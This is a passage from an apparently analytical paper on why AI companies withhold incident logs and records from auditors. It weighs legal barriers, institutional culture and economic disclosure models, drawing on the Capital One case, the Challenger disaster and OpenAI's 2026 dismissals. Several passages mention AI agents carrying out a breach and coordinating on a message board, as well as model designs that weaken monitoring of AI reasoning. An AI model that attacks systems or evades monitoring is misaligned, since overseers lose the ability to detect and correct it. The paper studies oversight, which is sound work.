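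Customers sued and asked for the report. In *In re Capital One* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia applied a two-part test. The first part required that a lawsuit was a real likelihood when Mandiant wrote the report, and both sides agreed that it was. The second required the bank to prove that it would not have had essentially the same report if it had expected no lawsuit. The bank couldn't prove this, since it had already arranged to buy the same work. It had paid for the investigation first from a retainer it classed as a "business critical" expense and then from its cybersecurity budget, and only later relabelled the cybersecurity payments as legal costs. The judge ordered the bank to hand over the report.

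The magistrate judge who first heard the dispute said that giving the report to employees and outsiders did not necessarily waive protection, according to *Disclosure Ordered of Data Breach Incident Response Report Prepared for Outside Counsel*, a note by the law firm Faegre Drinker. He treated the wide distribution as a sign that the bank needed the report for business and regulatory reasons. The district judge agreed with that reasoning and didn't need to decide whether the bank had waived protection.

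This may be the more serious problem for an AI company. A developer that gives an incident analysis to an auditor creates evidence that the analysis served a purpose other than preparing for a lawsuit. A developer that investigates an incident because its Illinois safety framework requires it may also struggle to claim that it would not have done so without the threat of a lawsuit.

Capital One argued that the ruling would push companies to drop their standing contracts with investigators or to hire unfamiliar investigators after a breach. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia replied that companies could protect legal work by giving it to a different vendor or team, or by defining a different task. Many of the lawyers interviewed had done something simpler and avoided written reports. One estimated that about 75 per cent of his cases had produced a written report before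 the ruling, and that at least 75 per cent now produced none.

This is good evidence for the formal view, because lawyers who had asked for reports stopped after a legal decision made writing them riskier. But the ruling did not forbid anyone to write or share anything, and lawyers working under the same law responded in different ways. Those at large firms with long-term clients were more inclined to decide case by case, while specialists who handled many small breaches for insurers tended to apply one routine.

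Privilege also does not cover facts themselves, and courts rarely protect records from the ordinary running of a business. The health insurer Premera tried to withhold technology audits from the two years before its 2015 data breach, but a court rejected the attempt because the company carried out such audits regularly.

This leaves the agents' transcripts and the June 27 alert from the Hugging Face breach unprotected, because both existed before anyone had a breach to take legal advice about. CrowdStrike's later analysis is different because OpenAI said it had hired the firm to assist its lawyers. That arrangement is common, and CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49 per cent of its investigations in 2020. Privilege could be a real reason to withhold CrowdStrike's findings from an auditor, but it would be a poor reason to withhold the logs the firm studied.

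### Trade secrets and contracts

A log can reveal how a company builds and protects its systems. It may contain the instructions a developer gives a model, the tasks used to train it, or the conditions that trigger a monitoring tool. American law protects such information as a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. A company that posted its logs online would lose that protection, and competitors could copy them.

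An auditor can read the logs without publishing them, though. Trade secrets normally stay legally protected when a company shares them with people who have agreed to keep them confidential, such as employees and suppliers. Capital One's opponents in court received the Mandiant report under a protective order, a court order that limits who may see a document and how they may use it.

AI companies have even agreed to share some secrets with their competitors. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement, signed in March 2025, lets members use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes. The Forum also set up legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. It reports that the exchange has led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but gives no examples. The exchange is a pilot limited to member companies, and it does not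 require them to share full incident logs. Still, six competitors found terms on which they could share sensitive information, and an outside auditor who builds no competing model should be easier to accommodate.

Contracts are the most direct formal barrier. An evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement can be sued for publishing a transcript, even if publication would help other auditors. But the company usually drafted the agreement, or at least accepted its terms, and can release the evaluator from it. Companies can also agree in advance to let evaluators publish after a limited review, as OpenAI did with METR while keeping a right to redact.

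A contract can also require disclosure. Businesses that handle payment cards must let a certified investigator examine card data breaches and share the findings with the industry's standards council. Their lawyers accept that plaintiffs can obtain these findings. After its 2013 breach, the retailer Target ran a second investigation under its lawyers' direction, and a court protected that one from disclosure. None of the lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed recommended two investigations as a general way to protect confidentiality, mostly because of the cost. Even so, the card industry's contracts provide for an outside investigation of a breach while still allowing companies to get private legal advice.

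Some contracts are harder to change because they protect someone else. An AI company may have promised a business customer that it will not store or share the customer's data, and it can't cancel that promise just because an auditor asks. It would need the customer's consent or a way to remove the data from what it shares.

### User privacy and the 20 million conversations

People tell chatbots about their health, finances and marriages, and rarely expect an auditor to read what they write. European data protection law allows a company to share personal data only on a legal ground, and generally only for purposes compatible with those it collected the data for. Companies also make promises in their privacy policies. Privacy concerns apply to incident reporting too. Ezell and colleagues note that voluntary incident databases usually leave out potentially sensitive material, such as an agent's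 reasoning text, even though investigators need it.

A copyright lawsuit has tested the limits of this argument. The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI in a federal court in New York and requested ChatGPT conversations, partly to see how often the system reproduced their articles. OpenAI proposed to search a sample of 20 million conversations and hand over only those that concerned the publishers' work. It argued that nearly all the others were irrelevant and that producing them would invade users' privacy. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and in January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order.

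Three safeguards made this possible. The sample was a small part of the tens of billions of conversations that OpenAI had kept. OpenAI removed names and other identifying details before handing it over. The publishers received it under a protective order that restricted who could read it and how they could use it. Those restrictions still mattered after the names were removed, because people can be identified by the stories they tell.

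The publishers were OpenAI's opponents in court. If OpenAI could give them 20 million conversations on these terms, it is hard to argue that privacy rules out giving any to an auditor who has promised confidentiality and has no claim against the company. Privacy is better seen as a reason to prepare the conversations carefully and limit access to them.

The order doesn't show that OpenAI could do the same voluntarily. A court order gives a company a legal basis for disclosure that an auditor's request lacks, and a judge can punish anyone who misuses the material. An auditor's contract offers weaker protection, and users might reasonably object that no judge had weighed their interests. The publishers could learn how often something happened from a large sample without names, but an auditor investigating one incident may need a particular user's conversation, with the dates and details that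 make the person easiest to recognise.

Most of this does not apply to the agents in the Hugging Face breach, because their transcripts came from OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI could redact stolen credentials and personal data without removing the agents' reasoning or messages. An AI company that cited user privacy to withhold an entire set of internal test logs would have to explain which people's privacy the logs would expose.

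### What a willing company could change

The main objection to the formal view is that most of these rules leave the company a choice, so far fewer of them are true barriers. A company can waive its own attorney-client privilege, share its own trade secrets in confidence, and loosen the contractual restrictions it places on evaluators.

| Rule | What a willing company can do | What it cannot change alone |
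|---|---|---|
| Discovery and liability | Write a factual record and accept that a court may see it | Whether somebody sues and what a judge orders it to produce |
| Legal privilege | Share logs and facts freely; keep legal advice in separate documents | How a later court will treat an analysis it has shared |
| Trade secrets | Give access under a confidentiality agreement, on its own premises if necessary | Secrets that belong to suppliers or customers |
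| User privacy | Remove identifying details, use samples and limit access | Data protection law, and the risk that a conversation still identifies someone |
| Evaluators' contracts | Permit publication, or agree to a limited review beforehand | Promises it has made to other parties |

Legal privilege poses the most difficult problem. A company that wants to show an auditor its lawyers' analysis can't know whether a court will later order it to show the same analysis to a plaintiff, so it must either refuse the auditor or take the risk. Congress has removed this uncertainty for some disclosures. Under laws passed in 2015 and 2022, companies do not waive privilege when they share certain cybersecurity information with designated organisations or make required incident reports to the federal government. Neither provision was written for private auditors of AI systems.

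In practice, lawyers often weigh the risk of waiving privilege against other risks, so their decisions about disclosure can differ even when the law of privilege stays the same. One told Schwarcz and colleagues that he always complied with requests from the Securities and Exchange Commission, because damaging a client's relationship with that agency would be worse than risking privilege. Many saw less point in cooperating with the Federal Trade Commission, which they expected either to lack the staff for a case or to punish the client regardless. When a foreign insurer refused to pay a claim without seeing the forensic report, the client and its lawyer shared it.

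Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, attribute telecom operators' reluctance to disclose AI failures publicly to commercial sensitivity and fear for their reputations, neither of which is a legal prohibition. The paper gives no measurements to support this explanation.

The formal view also does not easily explain why lawyers are so careful when the legal risk is small. Most cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit, and relatively few of the lawsuits reach discovery. Yet specialist law firms were the most committed to secrecy, even though their cases were typically smaller and less likely to bring large litigation costs. Schwarcz and colleagues suspect that these firms emphasise privilege partly because it keeps lawyers in charge of the work. Other lawyers described the specialists' approach as "cookie cutter", meaning that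 the specialists followed the same procedure for every client, whether or not a lawsuit was likely.

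## The view that institutional culture prevents disclosure

On the cultural view, many refusals at AI companies result from routine, as did the specialist lawyers' practice of treating every client's breach findings as secret. An engineer who gets a request from an outside auditor may go by what her colleagues have sent to outsiders before, rather than look up a policy or estimate the cost of a lawsuit. If they have never sent anything, she doesn't either.

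Most of the theory comes from two sociologists, Max Weber and Diane Vaughan. Weber thought that officials deliberately keep more secrets than their work requires. Vaughan described an organisation in which information didn't reach outsiders even though nobody meant to keep it secret.

### Officials who keep more secrets than they need

Weber, writing in the early twentieth century, counted large private companies as bureaucracies along with government offices. In *Economy and Society* (translated by Roth and Wittich, 1968), he accepts that diplomats have to do much of their negotiating in private, armies have to hide their plans, and businesses have to keep things from competitors. But he argues that officials carry secrecy far beyond these areas because it protects their power, and that bureaucracies defend few things "so fanatically" as the office secret. Whoever supervises the officials,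 whether a king or a parliament, is an amateur facing experts. Officials keep that advantage by keeping the facts to themselves, so they resist when a parliament tries to investigate for itself.

In another passage, quoted in Healy's *Official Secrets* (2006), Weber says officials gain this advantage by learning facts on the job and building up a store of documents that nobody else has. An AI company's logs are a store of this kind. Weber also thought that secrets are safer in a company's books than in a public authority's files, and that businesses know their own field better than the officials who try to influence them. If he was right, an auditor of an AI company starts from a weaker position than a parliament questioning a ministry.

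To apply Weber's distinction, we can ask whether a company's work requires the secret. A company can easily argue that it needs to hide a training method from a competitor. It would find it harder to justify withholding an old alert from an auditor who has promised confidentiality and builds no models. The company could reply that the auditor's findings might still reach a competitor or a court, and Weber doesn't say how unlikely that must be before the work no longer requires secrecy.

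Weber may not have been describing culture. Officials who hide facts to keep their power have a motive, which looks more like calculation. *Weber* (2009), a commentary in Harper's, takes him this way and argues that secrecy mostly protected bureaucrats from facts that would have shown they had acted foolishly, corruptly or criminally. But Weber also attributes officials' resistance to "a sure power instinct", which suggests something less deliberate. This part of his argument fits the cultural view. An official who refuses to release a harmless file gains nothing from that refusal, but he is defending a general practice of not showing files, which he probably learned with the rest of the job.

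### Secrets that nobody keeps

Vaughan studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The shuttle's solid rocket boosters had often come back damaged from earlier flights, and the night before the launch the contractor's engineers warned that cold weather made the boosters' seals dangerous. The accepted explanation afterwards was that managers knew the risk, broke the rules about reporting safety concerns to their superiors, and launched to keep to the schedule.

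Vaughan told Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that the disaster had at first looked to her like a typical case of misconduct, but she changed her mind after reading the records. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, she drew on interviews and on more than 200,000 documents from NASA and its contractors, and concluded that the managers had followed NASA's rules.

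She then had to explain why nobody outside the group responsible for the boosters had noticed a problem that had been growing since 1977. Part of her answer is "structural secrecy", meaning that the structure of an organisation, and of its relations with its regulators, prevents people from knowing what goes on inside it. Large organisations divide work among groups, ranks and sites, so most people can't see what the others do. Specialists use language that outsiders can't follow. Rules requiring wide distribution of information can make this worse, because people receive so much paper that they leave much of it unread. Summaries are shorter, but they have to leave things out.

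NASA had a review process to overcome these problems. Before each flight, every group presented its risk assessment to reviewers whose job was to find flaws in it. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, and the reviewers received far more material than they could absorb, so they relied on briefings and could challenge only what each group chose to present. The booster group sincerely believed the damage was acceptable and had data to support this, so the reviewers came to believe it too.

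The same thing happened on a smaller scale the night before the launch. Thirty-four people in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed the cold on a teleconference without video. The contractor's representatives left the line to talk privately, and its managers overruled their own engineers, who had recommended against launching. When the contractor returned and recommended a launch, nobody at the other two sites knew that the engineers still objected. The engineers didn't know that people elsewhere had expected the launch to be stopped. After the disaster, two investigators compared temperature with booster damage across all the launches, using data the engineers already had but had never charted that way, and found a clear link.

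The officials Weber describes know what they are withholding, so a parliament with the power to see their files would learn it. Under structural secrecy, different teams hold parts of the finding, and there may be no chart or other document that combines them for an auditor to request. The auditor needs access to all those teams and enough time to compare what they know. A legal right to documents would help the auditor much less than it would help Weber's parliament.

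Structural secrecy is therefore not quite the same as culture, and Vaughan treats them separately. She describes culture as the solutions a group works out for shared situations, remembers and passes on. At NASA, the booster group's shared belief that the damage was acceptable lasted partly because outsiders couldn't see enough to question it. A company could reduce structural secrecy by reorganising its teams without changing how its staff feel about outsiders.

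Vaughan's account is more convincing about the years before the launch than about the night before it. The contractor's managers may not have broken any rule that night, but they heard their engineers' warning and chose to overrule it. According to Columbia Magazine, they did so under pressure from NASA.

OpenAI's account of the June 27 alert fits her theory fairly well, because on-call staff knew about the agents' message board but their leaders did not see why it mattered. If nobody wrote down how the facts were connected, an auditor who asked for the full record of that decision might receive only a few short messages. The auditor would suspect OpenAI of withholding the rest, even though no other records existed.

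How a company organises its safety work also affects what an auditor can learn. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives an argument for moving work on biological and cyber risks into the teams that build the systems, which is that warnings sent to a central risk team can be filed instead of acted on. Analysts who sit beside the engineers will probably learn more about the systems, but an auditor would have to find and question several teams instead of one, and each might know only its own part.

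### Canadian police and the race of suspects

Canadian police forces come close to a case that would support the cultural view, in which organisations withhold information although most of them have no rule requiring them to. Criminologists need the race of victims and accused people to find out whether police and courts treat Black and Aboriginal people differently. Owusu-Bempah (2022), in *Race Based Criminal Justice Data in the Canadian Context*, traces the public argument over collecting this information back to Toronto in 1989. More than twenty years later, Millar and Owusu-Bempah (2011), in *Whitewashing Criminal Justice in Canada*, examined what police forces reported and concluded that the forces were suppressing data on race.

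Most of the Canadian police forces studied did not report race, but only 20 per cent had an explicit policy against reporting it, according to the University of Toronto's *Canadian police agencies suppressing data on race, says criminology study*. More than 30 per cent of the forces must therefore have withheld race without such a policy. They also had no duty to report it, because Canadian police supply all their data to the national statistics centre voluntarily, as Millar and Owusu-Bempah note.

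The national surveys left large gaps. The Uniform Crime Reporting survey, which nearly all Canadian police services have answered since 1962, does not include race. A homicide survey and a more detailed survey of individual incidents record whether someone is Aboriginal, but no other racial category. Some other surveys use only the category "visible minority", which combines groups that are over-represented in the justice system with groups that are under-represented. These differences can cancel out, so the total may hide a serious disparity affecting one group.

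People who opposed reporting feared that the figures would encourage racial profiling or stigmatise whole communities. This was reasonable, since a high arrest rate may reflect how police treat a group, but newspapers may report it as a fact about how the group behaves. Millar and Owusu-Bempah reply that when the figures are withheld, police can still profile by race and communities can still be stigmatised, but the public has no numbers with which to check. The University of Toronto reports that they also say police spend millions of dollars a year on reducing discrimination and can't properly evaluate the results without this information.

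Comparing written policy with practice helps separate rules from custom. A written ban can explain the practice in at most a fifth of the forces, so the rest need another explanation. The criminologist Scot Wortley suggested one in the title of a 1999 article, cited by Millar and Owusu-Bempah, that called research on race and crime "a northern taboo". Institutional culture is supposed to work much like a taboo, in that people know what not to do without reading it anywhere.

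Still, the case is less clear than the 20 per cent figure suggests. An officer who fills in a form with no box for race isn't observing a taboo, although the people who designed the form may have been. Millar and Owusu-Bempah argue that when powerful institutions keep knowledge secret, or refuse to discover it, they serve their own interests at the public's expense. A police force that expected its figures to look bad may also have withheld them out of self-interest rather than because of a taboo. One could test this by checking whether forces with smaller disparities reported more often, but that requires the missing figures.

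At least one force, the police in Kingston, Ontario, chose differently and ran its own data collection project, the subject of a 2006 article that Millar and Owusu-Bempah cite. In 2017 Wortley helped Ontario's government develop standards for collecting and publishing race data across the public sector, according to *Scot Wortley*, a profile by the publisher Emond. If custom was the main obstacle, we would expect Ontario's police to have adopted those standards slowly and unevenly, with some forces reporting only what was required.

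### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evidence about the culture inside AI companies comes mostly from people who have left them. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI told AFP that it had parted ways with three people who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". AFP, citing the Wall Street Journal, named them in The Standard as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had recently posted about the dangers of AI. Three weeks earlier, Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy" with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

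On October 8 the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, and each gave their own account on X. According to the Indian Express (2026) and the Financial Express, they described three different reasons for their dismissals.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | The way he communicated with METR. OpenAI told him this verbally, with no details and nothing in writing | He was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and "talking to METR was my job" |
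| Mikita Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to mean that he had leaked intellectual property | He leaked nothing, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details before sharing material |
| Jasmine Wang | She accessed an executive's email inbox | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting. She asked the IT team twice to remove it, opened a sensitive email by mistake, and told the executive immediately |

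They also denied telling The Information, a technology news site, about new model designs that make an AI system's reasoning harder to monitor. Korbak had warned colleagues inside OpenAI for months about losing the ability to monitor that reasoning, and he believed the company fired him for this. Scripps News reported that Balesni wrote that OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

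Their letter was mostly about the people who remained. They wrote that the way the dismissals were communicated inside and outside OpenAI had left former colleagues scared to speak up, or to work in ways that had been normal a week earlier. Staff no longer knew what they were allowed to do when working with outside experts. The three also wrote that OpenAI had been developing its internal policies as the Hugging Face investigation unfolded, because it had never faced such an incident. Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next, without learning why.

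OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day. They said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and had uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns or speaking out, and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They promised to remain extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes. They also said many OpenAI researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations, and that the company was finalising contracts with outside assessors and was committed to embedding them. They agreed with the letter that the whole industry should preserve the ability to monitor advanced models. They gave no further details of the violations, because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private and they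 didn't think a public exchange would resolve anything.

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, that it gave their handling of sensitive information as the reason, and that its staff are allowed to work with outside safety groups in at least some ways. In its public reply, OpenAI did not contest that Korbak was its main technical contact for METR or that Wang had received access to the inbox for her work. The two sides disagree about whether the three broke a rule and whether that was the real reason OpenAI dismissed them.

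OpenAI has not published the policies or what its investigation found, so any of the three explanations for withholding could still be right. If a written policy plainly prohibited what Korbak told METR, the company was enforcing a formal barrier. But the three wrote that Balesni had acted within the company's norms "as they stood at the time", and people usually cite norms when they have no written rule to cite. If OpenAI was still writing the rules, its managers and researchers may have relied on different unwritten ideas about what they could tell an auditor. If OpenAI used its information policies to remove critics, which it denies, the dismissals would be calculated. Wang's dismissal is weak evidence for any of these explanations, since the reason she reports has little to do with what auditors may see.

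It would help to know how OpenAI treated other people who did the same things. If colleagues shared similar material with METR and kept their jobs, the written policy can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI could also be right that the three did something much worse than they have described.

Three people with a grievance say their former colleagues are afraid, so the claim needs independent confirmation. But it is plausible even if everything OpenAI says is true. Korbak says a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. Employees who hear about this and don't know exactly what he did wrong have a good reason to avoid auditors altogether. An engineer who would have answered a question from METR in September might now send it to a lawyer or leave it unanswered. OpenAI could reduce this risk by telling its employees in writing what they may share with outside assessors,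 without discussing the three researchers.

### The "Right to Warn" letter and other complaints from 2024

AI company employees had made similar complaints two years earlier. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* describes a 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", from more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it. The signatories asked companies to support "a culture of open criticism" and not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. OpenAI answered that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and to a safety committee that included board members.

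About half of the signatories withheld their names. This may suggest a culture in which people feared how colleagues would react if they spoke, but they may also have feared losing a great deal of money. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently had to retreat from a written policy that threatened to take back stock options from departing employees who didn't cooperate with the company's exit terms. The signatories themselves emphasize a third explanation, writing that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

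Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of highly capable AI. He also said that the company's communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over what was appropriate to publish. If researchers stop proposing such papers, rather than having them blocked by communications staff, there may be no decision for an outsider to find. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

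An earlier dismissal resembles those of October 2026. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, the main official reason for firing Leopold Aschenbrenner was that he had leaked information in a document he shared with outside researchers. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI told him it was firing him, instead of giving him a warning, because of a memo about the company's security, and that he had already received an official warning for sharing that memo with the board. We have only Aschenbrenner's word for these claims, though Mowshowitz had seen no denial of them. If they are accurate, some people at OpenAI expected staff to keep bad news even from the board, which is close to the behaviour Weber described.

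By September 2026, employees at OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing their fears about AI in public, under their own names. Perhaps people took two years to trust that the threat to their stock options had gone, as one would expect if the cultural view is right. They may also have become more worried about AI. But calling a company reckless is different from handing its records to an auditor. A company can encourage spirited argument among its staff, as OpenAI says it does, and still have a strong custom of not sharing logs and incident records with outsiders.

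### Finding evidence of culture that isn't the withholding itself

It is circular to argue that a company withholds its records because it has a culture of secrecy, and then cite the withheld records as proof of that culture. No refusal could count against such an argument. This objection partly applies to the Canadian taboo, because much of the evidence for the taboo is that forces without a ban still didn't report race.

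Vaughan largely avoided the problem. She found the booster group's beliefs in memos and risk assessments that engineers had written over the preceding years, rather than inferring them from the decision to launch. She also compared what managers did with the text of NASA's rules. She could do this because a presidential commission had collected the documents and placed them in the National Archives. A researcher who wanted to repeat her study at an AI company would need the records that the company withholds.

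A staff survey would be easier to arrange. A researcher could describe several records to employees at different companies, such as a harmless alert, an embarrassing alert and a transcript containing a user's name, and ask whether they would show each one to an auditor who had promised confidentiality, whether a rule prohibited it, and what their colleagues would think. If employees would withhold even the harmless alert and expected disapproval for sharing it, that would be good evidence of culture, especially if they wrongly believed a rule prohibited it. If they would withhold only what the written policy covered, that would support the formal view. If they would withhold only the embarrassing alert, that would suggest a calculated choice.

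Researchers have asked hospital staff similar questions about errors they didn't report. At an AI company, an outsider would have to run the survey and keep names confidential, since frightened employees won't admit their fear to their employer. The researcher should also ask before an incident happens, because people tend to justify their actions afterwards.

Another approach is to compare teams that work under the same policy. If one team regularly gives records to outside evaluators and another never does, the policy doesn't explain the difference. The teams would need to hold similar records, because a security team's logs may be more dangerous to share than a product team's. People who change teams would be especially informative. An engineer who shared records freely in her old team but stops within a few months of joining a new one has probably learned this from her new colleagues.

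A second objection, even to good evidence of this kind, is that a written policy may simply record the existing culture. Managers who write a policy often describe what their staff already do. The one-fifth of Canadian police forces with an explicit ban may have had the same custom as their neighbours and written it down. Vaughan includes rules among the things that a group's culture produces, so on her definition we shouldn't expect a sharp boundary between policy and culture.

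The order of events can help show whether a rule is what prevents disclosure. If forces had stopped reporting race long before the ban, the ban probably changed little, and so would repealing it. If they stopped only when the ban came in, the ban mattered. The same question applies to the policies that OpenAI says its three researchers broke: when did the company write them, and had staff previously shared the same kinds of material with outside evaluators without anyone objecting? OpenAI presumably has the dated policies and old emails that would answer this.

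## The view that withholding is a calculated choice

On the view that withholding is a calculated choice, a company withholds an incident record because it expects to lose more than it gains by sharing it. Economists have studied such choices for more than forty years, mostly by asking when a company will tell investors what it knows. They first showed that, under certain conditions, nearly every company discloses without any law requiring it.

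### Why silence can be bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom both published versions of this result in 1981. One model in Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) concerns a salesman who can withhold some of what he knows. Buyers expect anything he withholds to be unfavourable to his product.

To see how this leads to disclosure, suppose there are many AI companies, and outsiders who saw their safety records would give them scores spread evenly from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Each company wants outsiders to rate it as highly as possible. It can hide its record but can't fake it, disclosure is free, and outsiders know that every company has a record.

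If nobody disclosed, outsiders would rate every company at the average, 0.5. Companies that score above 0.5 would then gain by disclosing their records. Outsiders would realise that the silent companies all score below 0.5, and rate them at 0.25. Companies between 0.25 and 0.5 would then have a reason to disclose, which would lower the rating of the rest to 0.125. This would continue until only a company with the worst possible record had nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this unravelling. Each company discloses to stop outsiders mistaking it for a worse one, so the argument doesn't require companies to be public-spirited.

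AI companies don't behave this way, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong for them. Economists have focused on the assumptions that disclosure is free and that everyone knows the company has the facts.

### When disclosure has a price

Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model adds a fixed cost of disclosure. Suppose this cost is 0.2, in the same units as the scores, so a company with a score of 0.7 ends up with 0.5 if it shows its record. At some score t, a company does equally well whether it shows or hides its record. Companies above t disclose their records, and those below t don't.

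The silent companies' scores run evenly from 0 to t, so outsiders rate each of them at t/2. A company exactly at t gets t − 0.2 if it discloses and t/2 if it doesn't. Setting these equal gives the threshold:

t − 0.2 = t/2, so t = 0.4

Two in five companies withhold their records, and outsiders rate them all at 0.2. A company that merits 0.3 is underrated, but disclosing would leave it with only 0.1 after the cost of 0.2. The threshold for disclosing is always twice the cost in this example, so at a cost of 0.1 one company in five would withhold, and at 0.5 all of them would.

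*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) describes a further result from Verrecchia (1990), that the disclosure threshold falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information hurts a company more. If that holds for AI companies, refusing to show a log that would settle a question should look worse than refusing to show a vague summary.

For an AI company, the cost of disclosure includes the staff time spent redacting records and the expense of having them checked, such as the computing credit OpenAI gave METR. Liability, bad publicity and help to competitors may cost far more. These costs also differ between companies, whereas the cost in Verrecchia's model is the same for all. Liability is greatest for companies with bad records, while competitors may learn most from good records.

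### When outsiders can't tell whether there is a record

In Ronald Dye's 1985 model, disclosure is free, but some companies have nothing to disclose and can't prove it. A company with a bad record can therefore stay silent and hope outsiders think it has nothing to disclose.

Suppose there are 200 companies and half of them have no record. Those 100 have to stay silent. They are no better or worse than the others, so their average is 0.5. Among the 100 companies with records, those below the threshold t also stay silent. There are 100t of them, and their average is t/2. Outsiders can't tell the two groups apart, so they rate every silent company at the average for both:

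(100 × 0.5 + 100t × t/2) ÷ (100 + 100t) = (1 + t²) ÷ (2 + 2t)

A company exactly at the threshold gets t if it discloses, so t must equal this average. Multiplying out gives t² + 2t = 1, and the positive solution is √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

About 41 of the 100 companies with records therefore hide them. Outsiders rate these companies at 0.41, although their real average is about 0.21. This hiding lowers the rating of the companies with no records, which also get 0.41 although their average is 0.5.

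An AI company may lack a record because a log was deleted after 30 days, a computing container reset and lost the activity, or nobody wrote up an alert. These things can happen innocently, so a company can plausibly claim they happened when they didn't. It can also claim that only part of a record is missing. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) models someone who can pretend to have a short trading record instead of showing a longer one with more bad results. An AI company could similarly hand over July's logs and say that it hadn't kept June's.

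Companies also influence which records exist. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company must report only what its risk assessments find, and the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments, it has a reason to do them badly or skip them.

The two problems make each other worse. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) gives an equation that combines them, and the table shows its results for the same range of scores.

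| Cost of disclosure | Companies with no record | Others stay silent below | Rating of a silent company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | None | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| None | Half | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| None | One in ten | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | Half | 0.63 | 0.43 |

In the last row, even some companies with better-than-average records keep them hidden. The fourth row suggests that a law could increase disclosure without giving anyone the right to see the logs. The law would have to require companies to keep logs and let outsiders confirm that they exist, so that fewer companies could credibly claim to have none.

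### What competitors could learn

The best evidence that companies withhold safety records because of rivalry comes from the self-driving car industry. For *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve people in 2023, each from a different organisation. Six worked in the traditional car industry and six in specialised autonomous driving, including one at a university. The interviewees described how they worked with records of crashes and near-crashes, and what they thought about sharing them.

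All twelve saw benefits in sharing. One called it "crazy" that so many self-driving cars were collecting the same data over and over in the San Francisco Bay Area. The twelve didn't think privacy was the main obstacle, since most already blurred people's faces. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest privacy may be just an "excuse".

They worried more about what the data would reveal. One interviewee said that after a serious collision with a cyclist or motorcyclist, the rider is usually lying on the ground, so his team used a person lying down as a sign of that kind of crash. A competitor who saw how the team had selected its data might work out the same method. Data could also reveal the design of a company's sensors, features it hadn't released, and the situations in which its software failed. The data was also expensive to produce, and one company had 600 or 700 people labelling it. "The data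 is the new gold," said another interviewee, who expected the first company with a solution to be the first to market.

Logs from AI agents could reveal similar things. According to Arnold and Llerena, one of the two models behind the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, so its transcripts would have shown competitors what it could do before OpenAI had sold it.

The study only partly supports the view that withholding is calculated. Sandhaus and colleagues also describe a "secrecy mentality" and interviewees who couldn't imagine companies treating safety data as a public good and competing on something else. One said that everybody hoped to have the only dataset with all the secrets. It is hard to call withholding calculated if a company keeps its data in case it proves valuable and never checks whether it is. The study also has limits. The researchers found their interviewees through personal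 contacts, which may have favoured people unusually willing to talk, and they didn't observe anyone at work. The interviewees were mostly engineers, researchers and technical managers, who may not have made the decisions they described.

The interviews were also mainly about giving data to competitors, academics or the public. An auditor who promises confidentiality and doesn't build cars is less of a threat. Several interviewees said they'd be more willing to share with academic partners, because the company's reputation would benefit and competitors would learn little. A company that withholds data by calculation should likewise become more willing to share when sharing would do it less harm.

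Some evidence exists for AI companies, though more of it concerns safety research than logs. The 2025 blog post *On closed-door AI safety research* applies the car study to these companies and suggests several reasons to keep research private. For instance, a company may want customers to see it as the only safe choice, or may not want to publicise a safety technique that it considers too expensive to use. The post cites a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers said the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than theirs. A researcher at Anthropic described a milder calculation, in which teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of publishing it.

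The post concludes that innocent reasons, such as lack of time, probably explain most unpublished safety research. Lack of time is a weaker excuse for withholding logs, because they already exist, whereas a paper takes a lot of work to write. Someone may have to redact the logs, however.

### The scrutiny that follows disclosure

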